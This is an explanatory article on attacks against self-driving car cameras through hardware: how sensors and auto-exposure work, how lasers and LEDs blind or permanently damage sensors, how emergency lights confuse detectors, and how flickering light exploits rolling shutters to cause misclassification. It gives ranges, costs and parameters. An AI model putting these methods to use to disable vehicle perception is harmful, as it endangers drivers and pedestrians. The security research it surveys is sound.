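# Attacks on self-driving cars through camera hardware

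## How a vehicle's camera turns light into an image

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, use cameras to find lanes, signs, signals and other road users. Neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples, interpret the images, and other software decides how the car should move. An attack on the camera hardware, or sensor-level attack, tries to mislead the vehicle by making the camera record or process the scene wrongly, for instance by shining a strong light into the lens or causing radio interference in the electronics. Most research on fooling vehicles has instead dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. For example, a patterned sticker on a stop sign can cause the network to misread the sign even when the camera records the sticker accurately.

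The camera itself has had less attention. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers. They found that much of the work altered either the network's input or objects in the street, and overlooked the many steps in between.

Cars use cameras for several jobs. *Computer Vision in Automated Parking Systems* (Heimberger, Horgan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the parts supplier Valeo uses forward lenses with a view of about 40° to 60° for lane-departure and collision warnings. Parking needs fisheye lenses, typically four around the car, that can each take in more than 180°. In more automated cars, cameras feed a computer that plans the driving. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) presents one such computer from Sony Honda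 Mobility and Honda. It combines data from front, telephoto, rear and surround cameras with data from five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This is called sensor fusion. Tesla's driver-assistance software uses cameras without radar or lidar, and comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program, openpilot, relies mainly on cameras. Whether cameras alone are enough is disputed.

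### From a stop sign to a grid of numbers

A red stop sign in daylight reflects sunlight in all directions, and a little of that light enters the camera's lens. The lens bends the rays so that each point of the sign falls on its own spot of the image sensor, the chip that converts light into electrical charge and then into numbers. A camera consists of this sensor, the lens, filters and electronics. No lens directs light perfectly, because dust, scratches, the edge of the aperture and reflections between the glass elements send some of it to the wrong parts of the sensor. Photographers call this stray light flare. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) point out in *ISETHDR*, a simulation study of driving scenes, that flare matters most at night, when a headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near it.

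Many cameras also have a filter that blocks infrared light. Silicon responds to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red and is invisible to people, and without the filter this light distorts the colour readings. Some designers leave the filter out because infrared helps the camera in the dark. STMicroelectronics, for example, lists automotive sensors for both near-infrared and visible scenes.

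The light then passes through a mosaic of tiny colour filters, one over each pixel, because a pixel alone measures only the amount of light, not its colour. The usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green filters. Where the image of the stop sign falls, pixels under red filters receive much more light than those under green or blue filters.

Each filter covers a photodiode, where arriving light frees electrons. The pixel stores these electrons as charge during the exposure time, the period in which it collects light for one reading. Vision Systems Design's *Scalable line of CMOS image sensors for automotive applications introduced* gives a capacity of 100,000 electrons for an automotive pixel 3 micrometres across. A pixel is saturated when it can hold no more charge, so additional light doesn't change its reading.

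At night the problem is instead too little light. Liu and colleagues calculate that in large parts of a dark road scene, a small pixel receives only a few dozen photons, or particles of light, during a 16-millisecond exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the number that reaches a pixel typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. If a patch of road should yield 36 photons per pixel, the counts will typically be off by about 6, and this noise can hide a pedestrian in a dark coat.

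When the exposure ends, the chip reads its pixels out row by row. Circuits for each column amplify the voltage of each pixel, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) explains, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it into a number. Gain is the strength of that amplification. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a study of how to design cameras for machine perception, write the pixel value as a simple product:

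$$I = E \cdot G \cdot \varphi$$

Here $E$ is the exposure time, $G$ the gain and $\varphi$ the light that falls on the pixel. The result is then clipped at the largest number the image format can hold, which is 255 for an 8-bit image. Suppose the white lettering on the stop sign comes out at 150. Doubling the exposure time would raise it to 300 and quadrupling it would raise it to 600, but the image stores 255 in both cases, and no later software can recover the difference. High gain can push a value past the limit while the pixel still has room for charge, so that part of the picture can be featureless white whether or not the pixel is full.

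Exposure time and gain have the same effect in the formula but different side effects in practice. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves, while higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. Yan and colleagues therefore keep gain as low as they can.

Frame rate limits exposure time to 33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames per second and 16.6 at 60, according to Heimberger and colleagues. Within that limit, the best exposure time varies widely. In the simulations of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), the best single setting for finding cars was 0.12 milliseconds in one test condition and 12 milliseconds in another. Sometimes no single exposure time works well. Liu and colleagues show a night scene at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist becomes easier to see as the exposure lengthens, but at the longest setting, flare from the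 headlights behind spreads over much of the cyclist.

### Shutters and high dynamic range

With a rolling shutter, the sensor exposes and reads the rows one after another, so the top of a picture is usually captured slightly before the bottom. With a global shutter, all rows collect light at the same time. OMNIVISION's *Automotive Image Sensor with TheiaCel™ Technology Eliminates LED Flicker in Exterior Cameras* describes a typical current high-resolution sensor, with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, 45 frames per second and a rolling shutter. If the read-out fills the whole 22 milliseconds between frames, each row starts about 10 microseconds after the previous one, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 60 centimetres between the first row and the last.

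Makers accept rolling shutters partly because they cost less. According to TechInsights' *Image Sensors Technology*, the manufacturer Onsemi considers a rolling shutter, at up to about 60 frames per second, good enough for present automotive use and says it avoids the complexity and expense of global-shutter pixels. STMicroelectronics does list several global-shutter sensors for cars.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a sensor can capture at once. Makers state it in decibels, and every 20 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten, so 120 decibels is a million to one. A scene with low sun or a tunnel mouth can exceed a plain sensor's range, so automotive sensors often offer high dynamic range (HDR) capture, which preserves detail in both very bright and very dark areas. Vision Systems Design gives 120 decibels for Sony's IMX390, a sensor for forward-sensing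 cameras. OMNIVISION claims 140 decibels for its front-view OX08B40. It says the first exposure alone provides 82 decibels, compared with 60 or less for its competitors.

A split-pixel sensor achieves high dynamic range (HDR) with a large and a small light detector in every pixel. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector has a hundredth of the large one's sensitivity, and the sensor reads the large one twice, at high and low gain. When daylight at a tunnel exit saturates the large detector, the small one still records the scene outside. Temporal HDR instead merges exposures of different lengths taken one after another, using short ones for headlamps and long ones for the dark road. Fast-moving objects can leave artefacts because they change position between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the method also relies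 on the lighting staying steady across the exposures.

### From raw image to driving decision

Before the image leaves the sensor, circuits on the chip may correct defective pixels, crop the picture, compress its tones and remove some noise. An 8-megapixel image with 12 bits per pixel, sent 45 times a second, comes to about 4.5 gigabits per second, which is difficult to carry over even three metres of cable. Sensors commonly output this data through a standard short-range interface, CSI-2, and another chip, the serialiser, converts it for a coaxial cable to the car's central computer. *X-CAR* (2022), a paper on a research vehicle, names two of the proprietary links used for this, GMSL2 and FPD-Link III.

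At the other end, a matching chip unpacks the data for the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn raw sensor values into a finished image. Its best-known task is demosaicing, which means estimating the colours each pixel didn't measure. For a pixel under a red filter, the ISP estimates green and blue values from the neighbouring pixels. It also reduces the number of bits per pixel, adjusts colour and tone, removes noise, and scales or crops the image for the software that follows. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) also lists sharpening and the correction of lens distortion. Manufacturers keep many of these steps secret, so researchers who test a commercial camera often have to guess what happens between the lens and the ISP's output.

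The image of the stop sign reaches a neural network only at this point. In the computer that Saito and colleagues describe, a separate sign-recognition program handles the sign, while the main network extracts features from each camera's image, places them on a top-down map of the surroundings, and merges them with lidar and radar data. The cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, and the main processing chain runs every 100 milliseconds. Each result in that chain carries a time stamp from the middle of the front camera's exposure, so that camera provides the time reference for everything else. The delay from shutter to planner output averages 296 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres.

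### How one frame sets the next

Control signals run back along the same chain. Auto-exposure is the feedback loop that sets exposure time and gain from the brightness of recent frames. It may run in software on the central computer, or, on more sophisticated sensors, on the chip itself. Texas Instruments (2023), in a tuning guide for its automotive processors, has engineers enter a brightness target on a scale from 0 to 255 and a tolerance on either side. In its simplest form the rule is a proportion:

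$$E_{t+1}G_{t+1} = E_tG_t \times \frac{\text{target brightness}}{\text{measured brightness}}$$

Suppose the auto-exposure loop's target for average brightness is 100, and the average jumps to 200 when a car drives out of a tunnel into sunlight. The loop halves the product of exposure time and gain for the next frame. One adjustment may not be enough, because clipped pixels read 255 no matter how bright the scene is. The average then understates the light, and the loop needs a few more frames to settle.

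Real exposure algorithms are more elaborate. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a paper on measuring the vital signs of people in cars by camera, reviews some that search numerically for the right setting and others that count very bright and very dark pixels. It finds that all these conventional methods give only one exposure setting per camera at a time. They also can't always keep up with an abrupt change in the light. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) puts the delay at 30 to 70 milliseconds for methods that predict exposure from the brightness distribution of earlier images, though it deals with phone photography.

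The exposure loop's performance also depends on which part of the picture it measures. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, measuring the whole image gave poor results, while giving more weight to the centre worked nearly as well as the best fixed setting. With centre weighting, a lamp near the middle of the view shifts the exposure more than the same lamp at the edge. Anyone who can shine light into the lens therefore has some influence over the settings for the entire frame, including the parts that show the stop sign and the pedestrians, without changing any software.

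### Phones and hobby cameras as stand-ins

Many published experiments did not use a vehicle's camera. Kühr and colleagues cite thirteen papers with tests on smartphone cameras and eight with tests on professional or semi-professional ones. Their own test rig, which costs about $70, is a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, with a wide-angle camera module. Researchers use these substitutes because phones are cheap and easy to get, and because a fully assembled product rarely allows access to the signals inside it. But the differences between these cameras and a vehicle's affect what the results mean for a car.

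Phone lenses move to focus, whereas vehicle cameras generally have a fixed focus, so an attack that depends on a moving lens may not work on them. Some automotive sensors also replace most of the Bayer mosaic with clear filters, in patterns such as RCCC (one red pixel and three clear) or RCCB (one red, two clear and one blue). Clear pixels gather more light, and in simulations by Liu and colleagues, a sensor with added clear pixels gave better images in near-darkness than an ordinary colour sensor. Because clear pixels admit every colour, a red laser that mainly affects the red quarter of a Bayer sensor should reach every pixel of an RCCC sensor. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence paper that considered the colour filters, so this is only an expectation from the physics. It would not apply to every car, since the OMNIVISION sensor above has an ordinary Bayer mosaic.

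High dynamic range (HDR) is probably the biggest obstacle to applying attack results from one camera to another. An attack that exploits the merging of successive exposures does not work on a split-pixel sensor, which captures bright and dark areas at the same time. A light that overexposes a hobby camera's whole image may leave detail visible on an automotive sensor. Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms, including phones, surveillance cameras and comma.ai's driver-assistance device, and found that the same kind of pulsed light darkened some pictures and overexposed others.

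In sensor size, though, a phone is a better substitute for a car's camera than the Canon used in one attack study. Kühr and colleagues give 32 square millimetres for the sensor of an iPhone 8 Plus and 332 for the Canon's. The pixels of the OMNIVISION chip, each 2.1 micrometres wide, cover about 37 square millimetres. An experiment with a phone can show that a physical effect exists, but measuring its strength on a given car requires a test with that car's sensor, settings and ISP.

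### Where an attacker can be

An attacker may be far from the car and target an object in the scene instead, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, aiming a projector at a wall or pointing a laser at a traffic light. Kühr and colleagues rate several attacks of this kind as possible from up to 100 metres. Most of them produce adversarial examples and leave the camera working normally, but a flickering lamp that lights a sign can exploit the camera's rolling shutter.

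An attacker at the roadside can shine light straight into the lens. Domeke and colleagues assume the attacker can see the camera and aim roughly at it, but has no access to its settings, software or raw images. This is a black-box attack, which needs no knowledge of the target's internal design or software. Its success still depends on distance, angle and the surrounding brightness.

Range seriously limits such attacks. Kühr and colleagues rated fifteen attacks in the sensor layer, of which seven work from up to 10 metres, four from within a metre and four only from within 10 centimetres. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about twenty frames. An attacker has more time if the car is waiting at a red light or moving in a slow queue.

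Attacks that require the attacker or a device to be within a metre of the camera include electromagnetic interference with the sensor and light that causes lens flare. They suit a stationary car, or a device hidden nearby beforehand. At 10 centimetres or less, the attacker is almost touching the camera or can reach the cable behind it. Kühr and colleagues include one attack that feeds false image data into that cable, which they judge to require purpose-built equipment and a group of experts. Because anyone this close could also tape over the lens, feeding in false data is worthwhile only if the false picture looks normal enough for the car to keep driving on it.

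## Saturation and exposure control: blinding a camera with light

Researchers call an attack "blinding" when a strong light stops a camera from recording part or all of a scene. The light can do this by saturating pixels, scattering inside the lens as flare, making the auto-exposure loop darken the rest of the picture, or permanently damaging the image sensor.

Saturation alone affects only a small area, because the lens focuses a distant lamp onto a small spot and only the pixels in that spot saturate. Those pixels reset before each exposure, so at 30 frames per second the loss ends within about 33 milliseconds of the lamp going out. To hide a traffic light by saturation alone, an attacker would have to place the lamp almost exactly in line with it, as seen from the camera.

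Flare makes the affected area much larger. It spreads light across the image, usually brightest near the lamp, and a strong enough source can turn all of it white. The flare disappears when the light goes out.

### A sign lost in flare

Suppose each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons. During one exposure, a road sign yields 4,000 electrons per pixel and the background behind it 2,000. Flare from a lamp then adds 9,000 to both. The pixels would have to hold 13,000 and 11,000 electrons, but both stop at 10,000, and the sign disappears into uniform white. Cutting the exposure time to one fifth makes the sign visible again:

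| Electrons per pixel | Sign | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flare, full exposure | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flare, full exposure | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Flare, one fifth of the exposure | 2,600 | 2,200 | 400 |

Random variation in photon count is about 50 electrons per pixel in the last row, so a difference of 400 is still easy to detect. But the shorter exposure applies to the whole frame. In a shadow that the flare doesn't reach, a pixel that used to collect 100 electrons now collects 20. If a pedestrian standing there reflects a fifth less light than the wall behind, the difference between them falls from 20 electrons to 4. The random variation is then also about 4, even without noise from the electronics.

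If the flare also covers the shadow, its 1,800 electrons add a random variation of about 42 electrons, which is twice the shadow's signal. A short exposure prevents clipping but can't remove the flare's noise. High dynamic range (HDR) capture helps, and Kühr and colleagues used it on their test rig to reduce the effect of a blinding attack.

### How a lamp darkens the rest of the frame

Auto-exposure makes this kind of cut automatically. Under the same simple proportional rule, with a target brightness of 100, a lamp and its flare that fill a quarter of the frame with clipped white at 255 raise the average from 100 to about 139, so the loop reduces the exposure to 72% of what it was. The white quarter stays at 255, and the loop keeps reducing the exposure until the rest of the picture has fallen from 100 to about 48. An algorithm that ignores clipped pixels or gives more weight to the centre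 would produce different numbers. After the lamp goes out, the picture stays too dark for a moment while the loop raises the exposure again.

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tested constant light and sudden changes in light on the Mobileye C2-270, a commercial driver-assistance camera that sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver of collisions and lane departures. They treated the camera as a black box and used equipment costing less than $60.

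For the constant light, the researchers put lamps 50 centimetres to 2 metres from the camera, both in darkness and in a room lit to 250 lux. They then used correlation to compare how the image's pixels were distributed over 256 shades of grey with the light off and on. A correlation of 1 means the distribution didn't change, while a value near 0 means the two distributions had almost nothing in common.

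In darkness, a white LED at full power lowered the correlation to 0.11 at 50 centimetres and 0.32 at 2 metres. In the lit room the values were 0.40 and 0.93, so at 2 metres the LED barely changed the distribution. A red laser pointer lowered the correlation to 0.15, and Petit and colleagues found that neither distance nor room light changed its effect, but they describe the result as partial blinding. The correlation also gives little indication of which objects disappeared, and a small white patch over a pedestrian could matter more than a large one over the sky.

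To test how the camera reacted to a sudden change in light, the researchers hung a black curtain behind the light source to make the camera as sensitive as possible, then switched the light on at full power. With the white LED, the picture took between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds to start returning to normal. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 to 23 metres in that time.

The longest blinding times in this experiment are easy to mistake for recovery times. The researchers give 5.3 seconds for an infrared lamp at 50 centimetres, but the lamp was on for about 5 of those seconds, and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after it went out. They list the blinding time for the laser as infinite, which presumably means that the picture didn't return while the beam was on, because a C2-270 worked normally with the laser off in another of their tests.

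Petit and colleagues argue that short bursts of light would be harder for a vehicle to detect than a constant beam, and each burst would force the exposure control loop to adjust again. A faster loop would shorten each disturbance, but a loop that reacts too quickly makes the picture's brightness unstable.

### From the laboratory to the road

Petit and colleagues also tested whether the camera's own warning software would fail. They played dashcam footage on an iPad in front of the camera and used a simulator to send it a vehicle speed of 130 km/h. The device detected the vehicle ahead when the laser was off, but its display was blank when the laser was on. This is stronger evidence than a change in the image because the test included the software that a driver would rely on. However, an iPad screen is much dimmer than a road in daylight, and the camera was not in a moving car.

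Aiming would be difficult outdoors. At 50 centimetres the laser beam was about 1.5 millimetres wide and the camera lens about 5 millimetres, so a small movement of the car or the attacker's hand would make the beam miss. An LED needs less careful aim because its light spreads out, but the light also weakens quickly with distance. By the inverse-square law, a lamp 10 metres away delivers only 1/400 of the light it delivers from 50 centimetres, unless a lens or reflector concentrates the beam. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors but left tests on moving vehicles for later work.

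As a defence, they suggest several cameras with overlapping views, because a narrow laser beam can hit only one at a time. The extra cameras add cost and need careful alignment, and a wide beam might hit several at once. They also propose a lens or coating that darkens under intense light, as some sunglasses do. It would leave the picture unchanged in dim light, but they didn't build or test it.

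### Lasers and permanent damage

In August 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu presented *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at the DEF CON security conference. In their blinding tests, the camera faced a calibration board one metre away, and they shone an LED and a red laser first at the board and then directly into the lens.

When the researchers lit the board with the LED, the centre of the image became too bright to show detail, and pointing the LED into the lens wiped out the whole image. The laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but it blinded the camera completely for about 3 seconds when aimed at the lens. The researchers don't say how long the beam was on, so the 3 seconds can't be taken as a recovery time. They also moved the laser around to imitate an unsteady hand. This reduced the light reaching each part of the sensor, but image recognition still failed.

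Holding the laser within half a metre of the camera for a few seconds permanently damaged the sensor. A black curve stayed in the picture after they switched the laser off, and they concluded that only replacing the chip would repair the camera. As they explain it, the laser heats the chip's surface unevenly, and the resulting stress and electrical breakdown can destroy the light-sensitive parts. They don't report what share of the pixels stopped working. Many sensors can fill in a few defective pixels from their neighbours, but this would not recover an object hidden behind a large damaged patch.

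Yan, Xu and Liu suggest that the laser in a nearby car's lidar could cause the same damage by accident, though they did not test a lidar. Their experiment is weak evidence for that risk because they held a laser on the camera for several seconds from very close by, whereas a scanning lidar sweeps short pulses across the scene. The danger from a particular lidar would depend on its wavelength and pulse energy, how long the beam stays on the lens, and the distance between the vehicles.

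*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* also included outdoor tests on a Tesla Model S, which had a single forward-looking camera at the time, according to slides by Liu, Yan and Xu. But the paper's Tesla results are for the car's radar and ultrasonic parking sensors. The only camera test it describes is the one with the calibration board, and it doesn't name the camera model. In a press article carried by MacSurfer, Xu said LED pointers had blinded the Tesla's camera and left it with a blurry red or white image. The paper gives no distance or duration for this and doesn't report how the car reacted, so it doesn't show that blinding the camera would make a Tesla steer or brake wrongly.

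### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency vehicles shine strong flashing lights at passing cameras without intending to attack them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), most of them at Ben-Gurion University and one at Fujitsu, studied how such lights affect driver-assistance systems, after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot switched on hit parked emergency vehicles. An earlier version of the paper, called EpileptiCar, used five driver-assistance devices sold online. Hope (2024) covered that version in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. The later version added footage from a Tesla Model 3 and from a car whose maker the researchers call "manufacturer C".

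They ran the recordings through four publicly available object detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. An object detector is a program that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software that uses the detector ignores objects whose score falls below a chosen threshold. None of the tests used the detection software that runs in the Tesla or the other devices.

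In one test, the Tesla's front camera recorded a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. The scores fluctuated once the lights were on, sometimes falling below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In the most extreme pair of frames that Feldman and colleagues show, SSD's confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

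The timing of these swings is good evidence that the lights caused them. With one of the lamps, the confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamp in the laboratory measured the same frequency.

The researchers tested a blue lamp and a red-and-blue one, each with seven flashing patterns, and the red-and-blue lamp impaired detection more. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames under the blue lamp. Under the red-and-blue lamp, a fifth of its confidence scores were below 0.4. With a lower threshold, the detector would find some of the missed cars but also make more false detections.

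Many driving systems add a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object from one frame to the next and could in principle bridge a short gap in detections. Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none made up for the lost detections in the recording they tested.

Darkness made the problem worse. The researchers used a phone to film a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away as evening fell. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. This fits the electron example above, since the same flare hides more when the car reflects little light.

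Feldman and colleagues attribute the lost confidence to flare, which changes the car's colours and brightness in the image. Auto-exposure may contribute too, because a flash that repeats 1.3 times a second gives it enough time to react, but it is probably not the whole explanation. In a test with the phone set to different exposure times, the scores also became less stable as the exposure got longer, which is what flare would produce.

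Higher gain had the opposite effect and made the scores steadier. This is surprising, because gain and exposure time brighten an image in much the same way. The phone may have shortened its exposure as the gain went up, but the researchers don't give the exposure times for that test.

### A proposed remedy

Software can try to remove the flare before the detector sees the image. Feldman and colleagues tested four existing flare-removal programs on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. None raised the average confidence of the older YOLOv3 detector above 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the untreated images, and all four lowered the average confidence of Faster R-CNN. Three of them also took at least 40 milliseconds per image, longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. These programs can make a picture look better to people without helping a detector recognise what is in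 it.

The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, processes each image twice. One copy goes through a neural network that removes the flare, and then to a detector that they retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector examines the other copy without changes, so that the system keeps everything it would have found anyway. A final step combines the two sets of detections. The table compares the original detectors with versions that use both flare removal and retraining:

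| Detector | Average confidence, original | Average confidence, with remedy | Scores above 0.5, original | Scores above 0.5, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the improvement came from retraining, which raised the average confidence to 0.80 without flare removal. The benefit also depends on the detection threshold, because the remedy lifted every YOLOv3 score above 0.5 but reduced the share above 0.8 from 24% to 7%. These figures measure only confidence in detecting cars, so they don't show whether the retrained detectors also report more cars that aren't there.

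Speed is less of an obstacle. On a desktop graphics card, flare removal and detection together ran at 38 frames per second with YOLOv3 and 27 with Faster R-CNN. The researchers had no access to the computers that carmakers use, so the speed in a car may differ.

### Accident or attack

None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues write "We do not know" in answer to that question on the project page for the earlier version. Tesla's detectors may behave differently from the public ones, and the cars' other sensors, including radar, might have detected a parked fire engine. Investigators had already identified distracted drivers as a primary cause.

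An attacker could buy the same lights online and switch them on beside a dark road. Feldman and colleagues treat the effect as a security problem if someone places the lights on purpose and as a safety problem otherwise. The camera receives the same light in both cases, so a defence that relies on signs of malicious intent would miss the accidental cases.

In response to their findings, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla replied that adversarial changes to a car's surroundings fall outside its reward programme for reporting security flaws.

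## Row-by-row read-out: flickering light that becomes stripes in the image

A rolling shutter exposes each row of an image at a slightly different time, so a light that switches on and off during this process brightens some rows and misses others, creating stripes. Dimmed LED lamps, which flicker too quickly for people to notice, often cause such stripes in indoor videos. An attacker can produce them deliberately and choose their width and colour. A neural network may misread a road sign that a person could still recognise behind the stripes, so the flickering light, unlike a blinding lamp, doesn't have to hide the sign.

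### From flicker to stripes

Suppose a camera reads 1,080 rows in 30 milliseconds, starting each row about 28 microseconds after the previous one. A lamp lights the scene, repeatedly switching on for 0.5 milliseconds and off for 0.5 milliseconds. The camera starts about 18 rows while the lamp is on and the next 18 while it is off. This cycle repeats 30 times during the read-out, so the image contains 30 bright bands and 30 dark ones. If the lamp has red, green and blue LEDs that flicker separately, the bands also differ in colour.

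These bands would have sharp edges only if each row recorded a single instant. In practice a row collects light for the whole exposure time, which is usually much longer than 28 microseconds, so neighbouring rows share most of their light. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe the lamp's effect on a row as an average over the exposure:

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{t_{exp}} \int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_{exp}} f(t)\,dt$$

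Here $t_y$ is the moment when row $y$ starts its exposure, $t_{exp}$ is the exposure time, and $f(t)$ is the lamp's brightness, from 0 when it is off to 1 at full power. The value of a pixel in that row is then

$$I = I_{ambient} + I_{lamp} \cdot g(y)$$

where $I_{ambient}$ is what the camera would record without the lamp, and $I_{lamp}$ is what the lamp would add if it stayed on.

A row that starts just before the lamp comes on still catches some of its light. A flash therefore reaches more than 18 rows. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, give a formula for the number of rows affected, which simplifies to

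$$N \approx \frac{t_{exp}+t_{on}}{\Delta t}$$

where $t_{on}$ is the length of the flash and $\Delta t$ the delay between rows. With an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, each flash in the example reaches about 22 rows. The middle 14 get the lamp's full effect, and about 4 on either side fade into the dark bands.

Longer exposures widen the faded edges until they meet. The table shows what share of its exposure a row spends with the lamp on, for the row that gets the least light and the row that gets the most:

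| Exposure time | Least-lit row | Most-lit row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 ms | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 ms | 33% | 67% |
| 1 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 ms | 33% | 67% |
| 2 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 ms | 44% | 56% |

When the exposure lasts 1 millisecond, exactly one flicker cycle, the stripes vanish because every row gets 0.5 milliseconds of lamplight no matter when it starts. A row that starts slightly later misses a little light at the beginning of its exposure and gains the same amount at the end. The stripes also vanish at 2 milliseconds and at every other whole number of cycles. Between these values they return, but they get weaker as the exposure grows because the incomplete cycle makes up a smaller share of the total.

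Photographers remove the flicker of mains-powered lamps by matching the exposure time to the flicker. In countries with a 50-hertz supply, these lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second, so an exposure of 1/100 of a second evens them out. This is a poor defence against an attacker, who can flicker the light at a different rate. On a sunny day, an exposure that long would also turn much of the picture white.

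### Why day and night pose opposite problems

In daylight the exposure is short, which keeps the stripes sharp. Köhler and colleagues found that one surveillance camera set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one. In the example above, a 200-microsecond exposure would blur the edge of a stripe over only about 7 rows.

But daylight also reduces the contrast between the stripes. If the lamp adds 1,000 lux to a road sign and daylight under dark clouds adds another 1,000 lux, the bright stripes are twice as bright as the dark ones. At midday under a clear sky, daylight exceeds 30,000 lux and the difference shrinks to about 3%. A shorter exposure doesn't help the attacker, because it reduces the sunlight and the lamplight by the same factor.

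At night, even a weak lamp can outshine its surroundings, but auto-exposure also lengthens the exposure. Light levels fall from more than 30,000 lux at midday to about 400 at sunset, so at the same gain the camera needs an exposure about 75 times as long for an equally bright picture. Liu and colleagues used a 16-millisecond exposure in their calculations for a dark road. At that length, even a very brief flash would spread over more than half of the example camera's 1,080 rows, and rapid, regular flicker would average out almost completely.

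The attack should therefore work best in moderate light, such as on an overcast day or in shade. A real vehicle's exposure time in those conditions depends on the camera's settings. Some automotive sensors use longer exposures to suppress flicker from LED lamps, which would also blur an attacker's stripes.

### A coffee mug labelled as perfume

Sayles and colleagues showed that stripes could make a neural network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. They lit objects with a pair of coloured LEDs and photographed them with a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone. They then ran the photographs through ResNet-101, a classifier (a network that gives each picture a single label) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

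To find an effective flicker, the researchers simulated the photograph that each flicker pattern would produce. A search program then adjusted the pattern step by step to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Because the researchers couldn't know where in the flicker's cycle the phone would start taking a picture, the program searched for patterns that worked from many starting points. It also allowed for changes in viewing angle and errors in colour.

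This method can't produce every wrong label. The stripes run straight across the picture, each in a single translucent colour, so some wrong labels are easier to produce than others. In simulation, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 99% of trials and "ping-pong ball" in 79%, but it labelled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labeled a real mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from various positions. At 1/750 of a second, the rate was 72% of 194 photographs. In a separate test of exposure times, the rate was about 94% at 1/750 of a second or less, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. This phone starts exposing about 400 of its 3,024 rows in 1/250 of a second (4 milliseconds), so narrow stripes blur together at that exposure.

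These results are for single photographs of objects that fill much of the frame. In simulation, the attack worked only when the object filled more than about a tenth of the image. A distant road sign is smaller than that unless the software first crops the image around it. Sayles and colleagues expected the attack to be used in dim or controlled indoor lighting, for instance to fool a smart doorbell.

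### A laser pointed at the lens

Köhler and colleagues wanted an attack that didn't require control over the scene's lighting, so they shone a flickering laser straight into the lens. Their equipment cost less than $90. They assumed the attacker could aim at the camera but couldn't see its images or tell when a frame began, so the stripes would land on random rows.

The researchers placed a printed picture of a busy junction in front of eight cameras, none of them automotive. The laser produced stripes in the images from the seven cameras with rolling shutters, which included a webcam, several home-security cameras and an iPhone 7, but not in those from the eighth, which had a global shutter. On the two cameras they studied in more detail, the number of affected rows closely matched their formula.

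They recorded stripes with a surveillance camera in a dark enclosure, then digitally overlaid them on existing videos, 50 from cars and 25 from surveillance cameras, to test object detectors. They ran about 7 million altered frames through SSD and Faster R-CNN, two of the detectors that Feldman and colleagues later tested with emergency lights. An object counted as hidden if the detector found it in the original frame but didn't draw a box in roughly the same place in the altered one.

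Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few broad ones, even when the laser was on for the same total time. The effect was strongest on small objects. At the cloudy-day exposure of 200 microseconds, the most disruptive setting hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 75%. At the sunny-day exposure, the stripes hid fewer objects because each row received less laser light.

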